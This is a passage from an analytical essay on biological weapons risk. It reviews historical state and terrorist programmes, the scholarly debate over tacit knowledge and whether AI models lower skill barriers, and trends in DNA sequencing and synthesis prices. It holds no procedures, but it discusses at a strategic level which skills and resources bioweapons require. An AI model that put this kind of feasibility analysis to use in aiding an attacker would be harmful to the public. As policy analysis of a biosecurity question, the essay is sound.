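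The United Nations experts were more sceptical. They wrote that outside conditions affect chemical and biological weapons far more than they affect any other weapons, and that natural epidemics depend on so many uncontrollable factors that their course is usually unpredictable. They expected the same of a deliberate epidemic. An attack might be more or less deadly than intended, which makes such a weapon of little use to a commander who needs a specific result by a specific time.

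A contagious agent saves the attacker work by spreading from person to person, but the attacker cannot control that spread. The UN experts considered chemical and biological weapons as dangerous to the country that used them as to its victim, whatever protective measures the attacking country had taken.

Biological weapons also don't deter an enemy the way nuclear weapons do, according to Koblentz. A government can deter an attack only if its rivals know roughly what it could do in return. A nuclear state loses little by displaying its missiles, because its rivals can't do much to protect their cities. A biological attack depends heavily on surprise, because an intended victim that learns about the programme early enough can organise medical and public health measures that greatly reduce the effect. A government with biological weapons therefore has to choose between a credible threat and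 an effective weapon. If it belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, announcing an arsenal would also mean admitting a violation.

According to Koblentz, secrecy also impedes civilian control of the programme and leaves rival governments with flawed ideas of each other's capabilities and intentions. A state may therefore pay for a biological arsenal that frightens its neighbours into starting their own programmes without deterring any of them.

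In a column called "Deterrence, without nuclear winter", the risk researcher Seth Baum proposed non-contagious biological weapons as one of two viable alternatives to a nuclear deterrent. Transcend reposted a reply to his proposal as *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (2015). Non-contagious weapons would not start an epidemic that could spread back to the attacker, but they would not solve the problem of surprise that Koblentz describes. They would also lack contagion, the one effect of biological weapons that has no nuclear counterpart.

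Most of these drawbacks matter less to a small group or lone actor than to a government. But unpredictability is a problem for any attacker, and a small group has fewer chances than a state to test a weapon beforehand or try again after a failure.

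## What did past programmes and attacks need, and what did they achieve?

Some governments have built large biological arsenals, and a few groups and individuals have tried to attack people with disease. These cases fit the claim that biological weapons need less infrastructure than nuclear ones, but they are little evidence that a small group could easily kill thousands. Neither of the two states in the table seems to have used its arsenal in war. The non-state attackers had far fewer resources, and their deadliest biological attack killed five people.

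| Case | Type of actor | People | Money | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | State | About 40,000 in Biopreparat, perhaps 70,000 in all | At least 1.5 billion roubles for Biopreparat's first 15 years | 1974–1992 (Biopreparat period) | Weapons from about a dozen agents; no confirmed use in war |
| Iraq | State | No reliable total | $100 million to $200 million | 1974–1991 | Stockpiled weapons, did not use them |
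| Rajneeshees | Organised group | About a dozen plotters | Unknown, probably small | 1984 | 751 people ill, no deaths |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Organised group | A small inner circle, in a sect of 40,000 to 60,000 | Unknown; the sect had over $1 billion in assets | 1990–1994 | No known deaths from its biological programme |
| Al-Qaeda | Organised group | Unknown | Unknown | 1997 or 1998 to 2001 | No weapon |
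| US anthrax letters | Insider acting alone, according to the FBI | One | Unknown, but he had the use of a government laboratory | 2001 | 5 people dead, another 17 infected |

There are no good cost figures for any of the non-state cases, so history can test the estimates of cost only for states.

### The Soviet and Iraqi programmes

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its leaders decided to build it at about the time President Richard Nixon ended the American one, in November 1969 (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). In 1974 they set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention the next year and violated it from then on.

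*Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the usual staff figures. Biopreparat employed about 40,000 people, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers. Another 15,000 worked at five military institutes, and about 10,000 worked for the Ministry of Agriculture on weapons against crops and livestock. Smaller numbers elsewhere brought the total to about 70,000, more than half the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. The staff figures all come from one source, Biopreparat's former deputy director Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992. Other estimates for Biopreparat start at about 30,000.

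Biopreparat probably cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, or roughly $2 billion at official exchange rates, which bore little relation to what a rouble could buy. The total looks low. For a workforce of 40,000, it comes to 2,500 roubles per person per year, about an average Soviet wage, which leaves almost nothing for buildings or equipment. Either the workforce was much smaller in the early years or the true cost was higher.

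Much of this money and labour went on things that someone planning a single attack would not need. Biopreparat kept factories on standby for wartime production. Soviet scientists studied about 50 disease agents, made weapons from about a dozen, and ran outdoor tests on an island in the Aral Sea. Managers sometimes gave the same project to several institutes to see which would do best, and some sites were workshops, garages or cover operations. The Defence Ministry also kept its older establishments running.

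The Soviet numbers therefore show the size of programme a superpower chose to have, and the minimum for anyone else could be smaller without being low. Even without the spare factories and duplicate institutes, the programme would have needed a core of people who knew how to make a weapon work, and nobody has shown how small that core could have been.

The Soviet case is also the best evidence that biological work is easier to hide than nuclear work. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Western governments were suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Outsiders began to grasp the scale of the programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

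Even then, Soviet officials kept denying the programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal documents from the period. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested sharing a little information with the Americans, and the defence minister objected that this would contradict the claim that the country had never had biological weapons. In August the foreign minister told his American counterpart that the country had no biological weapons. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the programme in April 1992 and ordered its end.

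The Soviet programme, with tens of thousands of staff and nearly 50 non-military sites, stayed largely hidden for about 15 years, while South Africa could not expect to keep even one enrichment plant secret. But the Soviet Union was a closed society with a powerful secret police, and few other governments could have kept the work of so many people secret.

Iraq's programme was much smaller. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Leitenberg (2005) dates the programme from 1974 but says Iraq produced and stockpiled its weapons only between 1988 and 1991. The first attempt, in the 1970s, achieved little, and the government closed it down before trying again in the mid-1980s. UN inspectors did not establish the full story until 1995.

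The US estimate that Koblentz cites for the cost of Iraq's biological programme is close to what South Africa said it had paid for its nuclear weapons. South Africa already had a uranium industry to build on, so the two programmes were not really equally expensive. Still, a wasteful biological programme can evidently cost about as much as a thrifty nuclear one, and South Africa's weapons staff was a tiny fraction of Biopreparat's. The claim that biological weapons need less infrastructure is about what a programme requires, and governments have often spent far more than that.

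Neither country's arsenal ever faced the test of war, so nobody knows how well the weapons would have worked.

### The Rajneeshees

In the early 1980s, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh built a commune in rural Oregon and came into conflict with their neighbours. Some of its leaders hoped to win a county election in November 1984 by making other residents too ill to vote. They tested the plan that September by contaminating food in local restaurants. At least 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. The plotters did not repeat the attack at election time and never won control of the county.

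About a dozen people took part. The commune already had a clinic and a medical laboratory, and the nurse in charge was one of the chief plotters, so the group had to acquire very little. This case is the best evidence in the table that ordinary facilities are enough for a biological attack, but it also shows how mild such an attack can be.

Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff. The attack came to light about a year later, when the guru fell out with his lieutenants and publicly accused them. Other small attacks may have been mistaken for ordinary food poisoning, so the historical record may be missing some of them. Investigators would be much less likely to overlook an attack that killed hundreds.

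### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the most important case because, unlike most terrorist groups, it had money, scientists and leaders willing to kill on an enormous scale. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put its membership at 40,000 to 60,000 worldwide and its assets at more than $1 billion. The sect recruited scientists in Japan, Russia and elsewhere.

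On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The group had also tried to make and use biological weapons from 1990 to 1994, without success.

The fullest account of these efforts is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project, which drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reprints the study's ten main observations, the first of which is that the biological programme failed, while the chemical one was even more capable than the subway attack suggested.

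Aum's leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept the programme secret but cut them off from people with the skills they needed, presumably including some of the scientists they had recruited. The sect's hierarchy could start a project quickly and fund it generously, but the people who held the power and money were poorly placed to judge how the work was going. Leaders persuaded, isolated or killed members who dissented, so there can't have been many people willing to report bad news.

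Police raids, or just the expectation of them, also repeatedly disrupted Aum's work on weapons, even though the pursuit was remarkably lax. The leaders rushed the subway attack because they expected the police within days.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, adds that a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement, and suggests that cults may be the organisations least suited to developing biological weapons. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, found that fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leaders also hindered complex engineering in the sect's nuclear and chemical projects.

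However, bad management can't be the whole explanation. The same leaders, with the same money and secrecy, ran a chemical programme that killed people, so the biological work must have been harder for them. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig put this down partly to practical experience, because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas biological work takes a "hands-on feel". The study concludes that chemical weapons are probably more accessible than biological ones to terrorists who want to kill large numbers of people.

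Outsiders found it very hard to judge what Aum could do. Before March 1995, the sect was not on the "radar screen" of American law enforcement, a senior official told Senate investigators. A few months later, those investigators listed biological weapons among the things Aum "had produced", which hardly fits the later study's judgement that the programme failed. Yuki and colleagues had years of access to former leaders and still found large gaps in the story.

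### The anthrax letters of 2001

The FBI eventually concluded that the sole culprit behind the anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. The letters carried slogans such as "Death to America" and arrived within weeks of the attacks of 11 September, so they had seemed to show that foreign terrorists had biological weapons.

Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the case. The FBI closed its investigation in 2010. A year later a National Academies committee, which the FBI had asked to review the science, found that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the material in the letters came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with a source in Ivins's laboratory, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The committee did not assess his guilt,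 and the FBI also relied on conventional evidence, such as records of his hours in the laboratory. The FBI's conclusion that Ivins was responsible is plausible, and no better-supported suspect has emerged, but it remains unproven.

If the FBI is right, the attack needed only one person and perhaps very little money, but that person had a long career in the field and worked in a government laboratory. In 2005, when the culprit was still unknown, Leitenberg argued that nobody could tell what the letters implied about international terrorists until investigators had identified the sender and ruled out a link to the US biodefence programme. The FBI later concluded that there was such a link. The letters are therefore strong evidence of the danger from insiders, but we can't infer much from them about what an outsider could do.

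The death toll from the letters isn't a reliable measure of what a person with the sender's access could have done, because the sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. Some of the letters told the recipient to take an antibiotic. Still, for somebody who simply wants to kill, a gun has been the more effective weapon. In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the journalist Peter Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot dead 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins had killed.

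### The record of official alarm

The letters had a far larger effect on policy than on public health. According to Bergen, they shaped President George W. Bush's view of the threat, and Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because of the false belief that Saddam Hussein still had weapons of mass destruction and might pass them to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members.

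Al-Qaeda worked on biological weapons in Afghanistan from 1997 or 1998 until US forces arrived in late 2001. According to Leitenberg, the group seems never to have obtained a pathogen or started laboratory work.

His monograph is the best-known critique of inflated claims about this threat. It opens with Bill Frist, then the Republican leader in the US Senate, who said in January 2005 that the greatest existential threat in the world was biological and predicted "an inevitable bio-terror attack" within ten years. No known biological attack caused mass casualties in that period. By 2005 Congress had appropriated almost $30 billion to counter bioterrorism and, according to the foreword, had done so with virtually no threat analysis. By then, official estimates of the number of states with offensive programmes had fallen by between a quarter and a third from a peak of 13 in 2001.

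Leitenberg also objects to the scenarios that officials used in exercises and planning. Many assumed repeated attacks of a kind he considered far beyond the current or near-term abilities of any known international terrorist group. Such an exercise can show whether hospitals would cope with an attack, but an audience can easily mistake it for evidence of how likely the attack is.

Leitenberg also compares bioterrorism with natural disease. Malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS were killing about five million people a year, and influenza had killed an average of 36,000 Americans a year since the late 1970s. The comparison is a good argument about spending, and Covid-19 has since strengthened the case for preparing for natural outbreaks, but it is a weaker argument about the size of the threat. A danger that has killed very few people so far can still matter a great deal if the worst case is bad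 enough, and past averages can't rule out that case. His stronger point is that officials had barely tried to work out what terrorists could do.

Fears about Soviet weapons scientists also turned out to be exaggerated. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western officials worried that unpaid scientists would go to work for hostile states or terrorists. A few apparently did, and Russian scientists said that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran. But according to Issues in Science and Technology, the predicted exodus had not happened by 1999, partly because few Russians wanted to leave their families and friends, even for more money.

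Officials have missed threats as well as exaggerated them. In the 1980s Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet programme, and before 1995 Americans paid Aum almost no attention. They missed much of what Iraq was doing before 1991, then overestimated it in 2003. Errors in both directions are to be expected when the signs of a programme are hard to detect, and these errors were often reactions to the last surprise.

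### Is the task hard, or is the record out of date?

Aum had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, and Rosenau took its failure as evidence that a deadly biological attack may be far harder than people often suggest. Al-Qaeda seems to have failed too, and made even less progress. Bergen adds the more recent case of Islamic State, which at its height had some 30,000 fighters and ruled a population larger than New York City's. Even so, its only unconventional weapons were relatively crude chemical ones.

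The opposite view is that there are too few cases, and most are too old. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, counts the sect and the 2001 letters as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. If a serious group had an even chance of success, two such groups would both fail one time in four, so the failures of Aum and al-Qaeda can't establish that the chance is tiny. Aum's biological work also ended before scientists had published the first complete genome of a bacterium. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning against the tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". He accepts that the barriers were too high for terrorists over the past quarter-century, but thinks AI and synthetic biology may now be lowering them.

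The objection that these cases are old applies less to Islamic State, which was active in the 2010s, when gene sequencing and synthesis were already commercial services. But there is little public evidence that it made a serious effort to build biological weapons. The difficulty may have deterred it, or it may have preferred methods it knew, as terrorists usually do.

Cheaper equipment would not have made Aum's leaders listen to bad news or kept the police away, but it might have eased the conflict between secrecy and skill, because a group that needs fewer experts has fewer people to recruit and trust. The organisational lessons from Aum are likely to stay relevant to large, hierarchical groups. They apply much less to a competent person working alone, who has no hierarchy to distort decisions and nobody to keep secrets from, but also no colleagues to supply missing skills.

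Both sides can also misread a failed attempt. Aum's accidents did not deter it, and it had significant failures before or alongside its successes with chemical weapons. Yuki and colleagues argue that the authorities should treat terrorists' failed attempts to make such weapons more as a warning than as a comfort, because a group that keeps trying may eventually succeed.

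## How much of the barrier is practical skill?

Aum Shinrikyo had money and equipment, but Danzig thought its biological work failed partly because its members lacked hands-on experience. If biology in general requires such experience, an attacker who doesn't need fissile material still needs skill, which is harder to buy than laboratory equipment. Specialists disagree sharply about how much protection the need for skill provides.

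### Kinds of tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill and judgement that people usually learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, traces the idea to the twentieth-century thinkers Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, wrote about the local understanding that guides buyers and sellers. Polanyi wrote about the traditions, learned practices and unwritten standards that science depends on.

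*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes three kinds.

- *Weak* tacit knowledge is judgement that somebody could write down but rarely does. An experienced cook knows that her own oven needs ten minutes less than the recipe says.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill. A surgeon can feel how hard to pull on a stitch, and a trainee learns this through practice rather than from a textbook.
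- *Communal* tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A restaurant kitchen can serve a hundred dinners on a busy night, although no single cook could explain how all the work fits together.

The 2023 paper suggests that AI assistants could reduce the need for weak and communal knowledge, but may leave the need for bodily skill largely unchanged. Whether this is right about communal knowledge depends on what the term means. An AI model that draws on many disciplines might stand in for an absent specialist, but it is much less clear that it could replace the habits a team develops by working together for years.

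### The case that skill is the main barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that collecting the information and expertise for a biological weapon does not guarantee success. Her 2014 book of the same name compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum's, and draws on interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes.

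*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, gives as one of its main examples a Russian institute that designed a weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions. The whole transfer took five years, and the result still differed from the original.

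Even excellent scientists needed years to learn how to make biological weapons. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that leading virologists at a new Soviet institute took about five years to acquire weapons expertise, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Former American weapons scientists told her they had needed about two decades, starting from nothing. Former weapons scientists from both countries often told her at first that a terrorist could easily make such a weapon. When she asked them to describe the whole process, they kept adding things the terrorist would have to know, and ended up much less sure.

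Nuclear weapons also require practical skill. Interviews with American weapons scientists in the 1990s suggested that a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a nuclear weapons physicist. Alex Spelling gives another example in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book. After experienced staff retired at the end of the Cold War, the US government struggled to remake a material for its Trident missile warheads. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore counts two barriers to a nuclear weapon, material and knowledge, but only knowledge as a barrier to a biological weapon. She thinks that knowledge is harder to acquire, though, because living organisms are unpredictable, and that experience with one organism helps little with another.

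She also argues that skill depends on organisation. Teams learn when they are stable, their members trust each other and people can move between projects, and secrecy makes these conditions harder to maintain. Iraq's government replaced capable scientists with party loyalists. By the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one despite starting 20 years earlier. She attributes this largely to political interference, secrecy and fragmentation.

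Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, applies similar reasoning to the way governments assess the threat. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal, she contrasts two models of biotechnology. In the "biotech revolution" model, the technology steadily becomes more powerful and available, and hostile groups readily exploit it. In the "biotech evolution" model, which she prefers, progress is slower because it depends on know-how, teamwork and local conditions. This model draws on case studies, some covering 20 to 30 years, in which innovations typically took 35 years to become useful.

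That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it measures how long a new invention takes to mature, and an attacker can use inventions that companies have already spent decades perfecting. In a more recent essay, *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel accepts that AI could become a concern for biological weapons but calls the possibility "distant", without saying how distant.

Both researchers think exaggerating the threat does harm, partly because terrorists may be listening. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Aum's leader wondered whether such American claims were a trick to make terrorists waste their time. Alexander Montgomery, another of the book's reviewers, half-seriously suggests letting them waste it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that these weapons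 are very difficult to make but not impossible, and that a group left alone might create the conditions it needs. The 2023 paper on AI raises the related worry that if AI makes laboratory work look easier, more people may try it, which increases the chance that one of them succeeds.

### The case that the barrier is overrated

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to attackers and so create a false sense of security. By their definition, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. They propose dividing practical skill into separate capabilities and checking whether an AI model could explain each one. If a model can explain most of them, they argue, assessors should stop presuming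 that tacit knowledge will stop an attacker and should test how well models guide people through each element of a project.

They conclude that AI models from 2024 could already give meaningful help. Part of their evidence is a series of dialogues with three models, which is good evidence of what a model can put into words but not of what a reader could then do. They also rely on a past case involving explosives, but that is chemistry, where Danzig says a written recipe is more useful than in biology. The Belfer Center agrees that language models can substitute for know-how that used to take decades to acquire.

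A more detailed challenge came in October 2026 from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* argues that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak wrote the paper with four colleagues, and the group has about 60 years of laboratory experience between them.

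| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement, at the bottom of the table, is a real barrier for novices. They say the literature on tacit knowledge is often about this kind of judgement, and that people wrongly apply its conclusions to basic skills. They also claim that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. Much of their argument depends on that claim, which is difficult to check in public because a full justification would come close to giving instructions.

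The evidence that people can learn basic skills is strong. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter the iGEM biology competition each year. However, most of these people had teachers, working laboratories and projects they could discuss openly, so their success doesn't show that a person could learn the same skills alone and in secret.

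At that rate, the United States awards about 1.3 million of these degrees in a decade. A defence that relies on attackers being inexperienced offers little protection against the people who hold them.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that her critics define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that somebody could write down. A novice can't tell whether an AI model's advice is correct, and even perfect instructions don't give the reader the skill to carry them out or adapt them. Some personal skill is unconscious, so an expert may not know what to pass on. Other knowledge belongs to a team or an organisation and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. George Mason University (2024), summarising her views, adds that new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create.

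This dispute is partly about what "tacit knowledge" means. No manual or AI model can supply it if the term means knowledge that nobody can put into words, but better instructions will gradually reduce it if the term means knowledge that people have so far failed to write down. We can't tell from either definition how often a person without this knowledge will fail. In their 2014 article *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime*, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson took a middle position that still seems reasonable. They argued that discussions of the threat often neglect tacit knowledge, but that information technology has partly eroded it.

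### Different outcomes, different attackers

The two sides are often assessing different outcomes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a programme as successful only if it produces a working weapon that can cause mass casualties. By that standard, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded. Iraq failed despite stockpiling weapons, and the Rajneeshees don't count at all. Jia and colleagues ask whether someone with no laboratory experience could complete the laboratory work. It is quite possible that such a person could do so and still be far from having a weapon that can cause mass casualties.

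The political scientist Jacques Hymans challenged her on this in the 2016 roundtable. He admired the book but thought it never made clear what counted as success. He also thought its own cases implied that mass killing might be easier than making a proper battlefield weapon, which has to be precise, predictable and safe for the side using it. The Sverdlovsk leak of 1979 came from a programme that, by her account, was still years away from a finished weapon. Hymans also pointed out that South Africa's biological programme, which she calls a failure, supplied weapons for assassinations, as its leaders had mainly asked it to do.

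She replied that Sverdlovsk was an accident and that an agent alone is not a weapon. Both statements are true, but they don't really answer Hymans's argument. Material from an unfinished weapon killed dozens of people, so killing on that scale may take much less skill than building a weapon that meets an army's requirements.

Her point about agents and weapons exposes a gap in the opposing case. She argues that assessments of new technology tend to concentrate on the first stage of the work, while each later stage requires different skills and can ruin what came before. The argument is weaker for a contagious pathogen, which might spread without further work.

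In 2016 Hymans called the idea of a lone terrorist making a weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". He also read Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book as showing that biological weapons are at least as hard to produce as nuclear ones. She rejected that reading and said only that the two present different challenges. Her work therefore does not overturn the claim that biological weapons need less infrastructure, but it is a good reason not to assume that they are easy to make.

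### From state programmes to individuals

Most of the evidence for the skill barrier comes from government programs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley acknowledges that her book covers only one terrorist group, Aum, and that Aum's resources and stable base made it more like a state than most such groups.

The fact that top scientists with state funding needed five years does not prove that an amateur has no chance. The scientists were attempting something harder, a weapon fit for a state arsenal, and the delay in Kazakhstan came from moving a process between two sites, which a person working in one place would not have to do.

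A lone actor, however, lacks the pooled expertise that did most to make the state programmes work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that no individual can hold every form of tacit knowledge, and that reproducing past work takes all of them. The anthrax letters are evidence against this if the FBI is right that one man was responsible, though he had long worked among experts and the letters killed far fewer people than her definition of a weapon implies. The evidence from state programmes therefore applies best to amateurs who want mass casualties, and poorly to trained insiders or anyone who would settle for a small attack.

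### From the laboratory to a weapon

Researchers often test practical skill with harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, rather than asking volunteers to make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that studies in which volunteers made a weapon might break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and that publishing the results could help an attacker. Success at the stand-in tasks shows that a person has some of the necessary skills, but it shows little about the rest if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that civilian expertise doesn't transfer easily.

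Failure at a stand-in task is just as hard to interpret. A volunteer may fail because of faulty instructions, or give up where a determined attacker would practise for another year. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that AI models often gave incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory trial with novices. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back.

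### What would count against each side

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position would look much weaker if untrained people regularly completed long, unfamiliar laboratory projects alone, with only written or AI advice. It would look weaker still if investigators found that a group with no experienced members had come close to making a weapon capable of mass casualties.

The RAND and SecureBio arguments would be weaker if motivated novices still failed at the hands-on steps after getting accurate advice and practising for several months. That result would distinguish missing skill from bad instructions as the cause of failure, which the 2025 trial could not do. The arguments would also be weaker if there were evidence that trained biologists often fail at routine work when they move to a new laboratory, even with full written instructions.

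Both sides want better measurement. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe what scientists who use AI can do in their laboratories, and Brent and McKelvey want tests that cover every element of success. But either side could dismiss an unwelcome result. Sceptics could say that a crude attack did not involve a real weapon, and their critics could blame a failed trial on an outdated AI model. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what outcome counts, the type of attacker and the time allowed.

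## What have cheaper DNA and laboratory equipment changed?

Practical skill matters less when a company or a machine does the work. Scientists can now buy genes they once had to assemble themselves, and some laboratories use robots to run experiments. People who argue that biological weapons are coming within reach of individuals often start from the falling price of DNA, so it matters how much of a project's cost is DNA.

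DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, whose order carries an organism's genetic instructions. Sequencing reads that order, while DNA synthesis makes new DNA from a sequence on a computer. Both have become much cheaper since 2000, but the price of sequencing has fallen far more than the price of synthesis.

### The price of reading and writing DNA

The biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson started the best-known series of DNA prices in 2000 and had to phone people for rough estimates of their time and effort. Carlson (2022) lists separate prices for short pieces of synthetic DNA and for whole genes, which are often at least a thousand bases long.

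| Year | Reading, per base | Writing short pieces, per base | Writing genes, per base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $0.05 | $0.15 | $4.00 |
| 2006 | $0.00075 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 2009 | $0.000008 | $0.08 | $0.39 |
| 2014 | $0.0000016 | $0.06 | $0.15 |
| 2017 | – | $0.05 | $0.02 |

The price of reading DNA fell about 30,000-fold up to 2014. The table omits Carlson's reading price for 2017 because it would put a human genome at about $5, and is almost certainly a slip or a different kind of measure. The price of making genes fell 200-fold between 2003 and 2017, but the price of making short pieces of DNA fell only threefold, mostly before 2009.

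In Carlson's figures, DNA cost less per base in genes than in short pieces by 2017, even though companies make genes by joining short pieces together. This is because his prices for short pieces cover an older production method. Companies can now make the pieces for genes in very small volumes on chips. In his 2025 update on his blog, Synthesis, Carlson gives a range of $0.00001 to $0.001 per base for pieces made this way, but warns that the data are hard to pin down.

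How the price of genes has changed since 2017 is less clear. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, updated its *Emerging biotech atlas part two* in August 2026. The atlas gives current prices of €0.10 to €0.30 per base for synthesis in general and about €0.06 to €0.20 for the cheaper gene fragments. These are well above Carlson's two cents, but that doesn't mean prices have risen, because the two sources probably cover different products and one may be closer to the lowest price on offer. They do suggest that the steep fall of the 2000s has not continued for ordinary genes.

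The price of longer, more accurate DNA is still falling. One manufacturer advertised it from $0.15 per base pair in March 2025 and from $0.07 in January 2026. (A base pair is one base and its partner on the opposite strand, so it counts as one base for pricing.) These are the company's lowest prices, and one company's price list is weak evidence about the whole market. Still, customers can now buy better DNA for the same money, an improvement that the price per base does not reflect.

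By contrast, the cost of sequencing, or reading, a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to roughly $1,000 in 2022. Data from NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, show that costs at the sequencing centres it funded dropped suddenly from January 2008, when the centres changed to a new generation of machines. CFG says some companies now charge as little as €100 to €200 per genome. At that price, writing a base costs around a million times as much as reading one.

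The official figures for the cost of reading DNA include labour, chemicals and machines, but leave out quality control, project management and most of the work of interpreting the results. Cheap sequencing has given scientists an enormous amount of data, but making sense of it still takes trained people.

### Why writing has not followed reading

Carlson had already called the picture "mixed" in Synthesis (2014), partly because useful data were getting harder to find. He explains the difference mainly by economics. A computer chip with more transistors is a better chip, so demand for transistors kept growing as they became cheaper. A company that has found the gene it wants needs only one copy, because living cells can then copy it without limit. Demand for synthetic DNA has grown, but only about as fast as the price has fallen, so in 2022 Carlson thought the industry's revenue had barely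 risen in ten years.

Many DNA synthesis companies have therefore gone bankrupt or been absorbed by others. Some have sold DNA for less than it cost to make, to attract customers for other services or to keep their factories busy. Carlson expects prices to rise occasionally, when suppliers can no longer afford their losses or competition weakens. He thinks that storing computer data in DNA could change this, because customers would then pay for every base. A forecast that simply extends the price decline of the 2000s leaves out these factors.

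### What expert teams have done

Since 2002, university and government laboratories have published studies in which they made viruses from synthetic DNA. In 2017, two Canadian scientists recreated an extinct horse virus for about $100,000, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. They aimed to improve vaccines and cancer treatments. Both were experts, and the $100,000 probably doesn't cover their salaries, training or laboratory.

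CSIS uses the case to argue that the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons have been falling for nearly a century. During the Second World War, the American biological weapons programme employed around 4,500 people on a budget of $60 million, about 3 per cent of what the Manhattan Project spent. Aum Shinrikyo had fewer than two dozen technical members, and two scientists made the horse virus.

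The falling numbers come from a state weapons programme, a terrorist group that failed and a medical research project, so they don't show the same task getting cheaper. The Canadian work is good evidence that a very small expert team can make a virus from synthetic DNA, but it provides little evidence about amateurs and almost none about the cost of a weapon.

### Benchtop synthesizers

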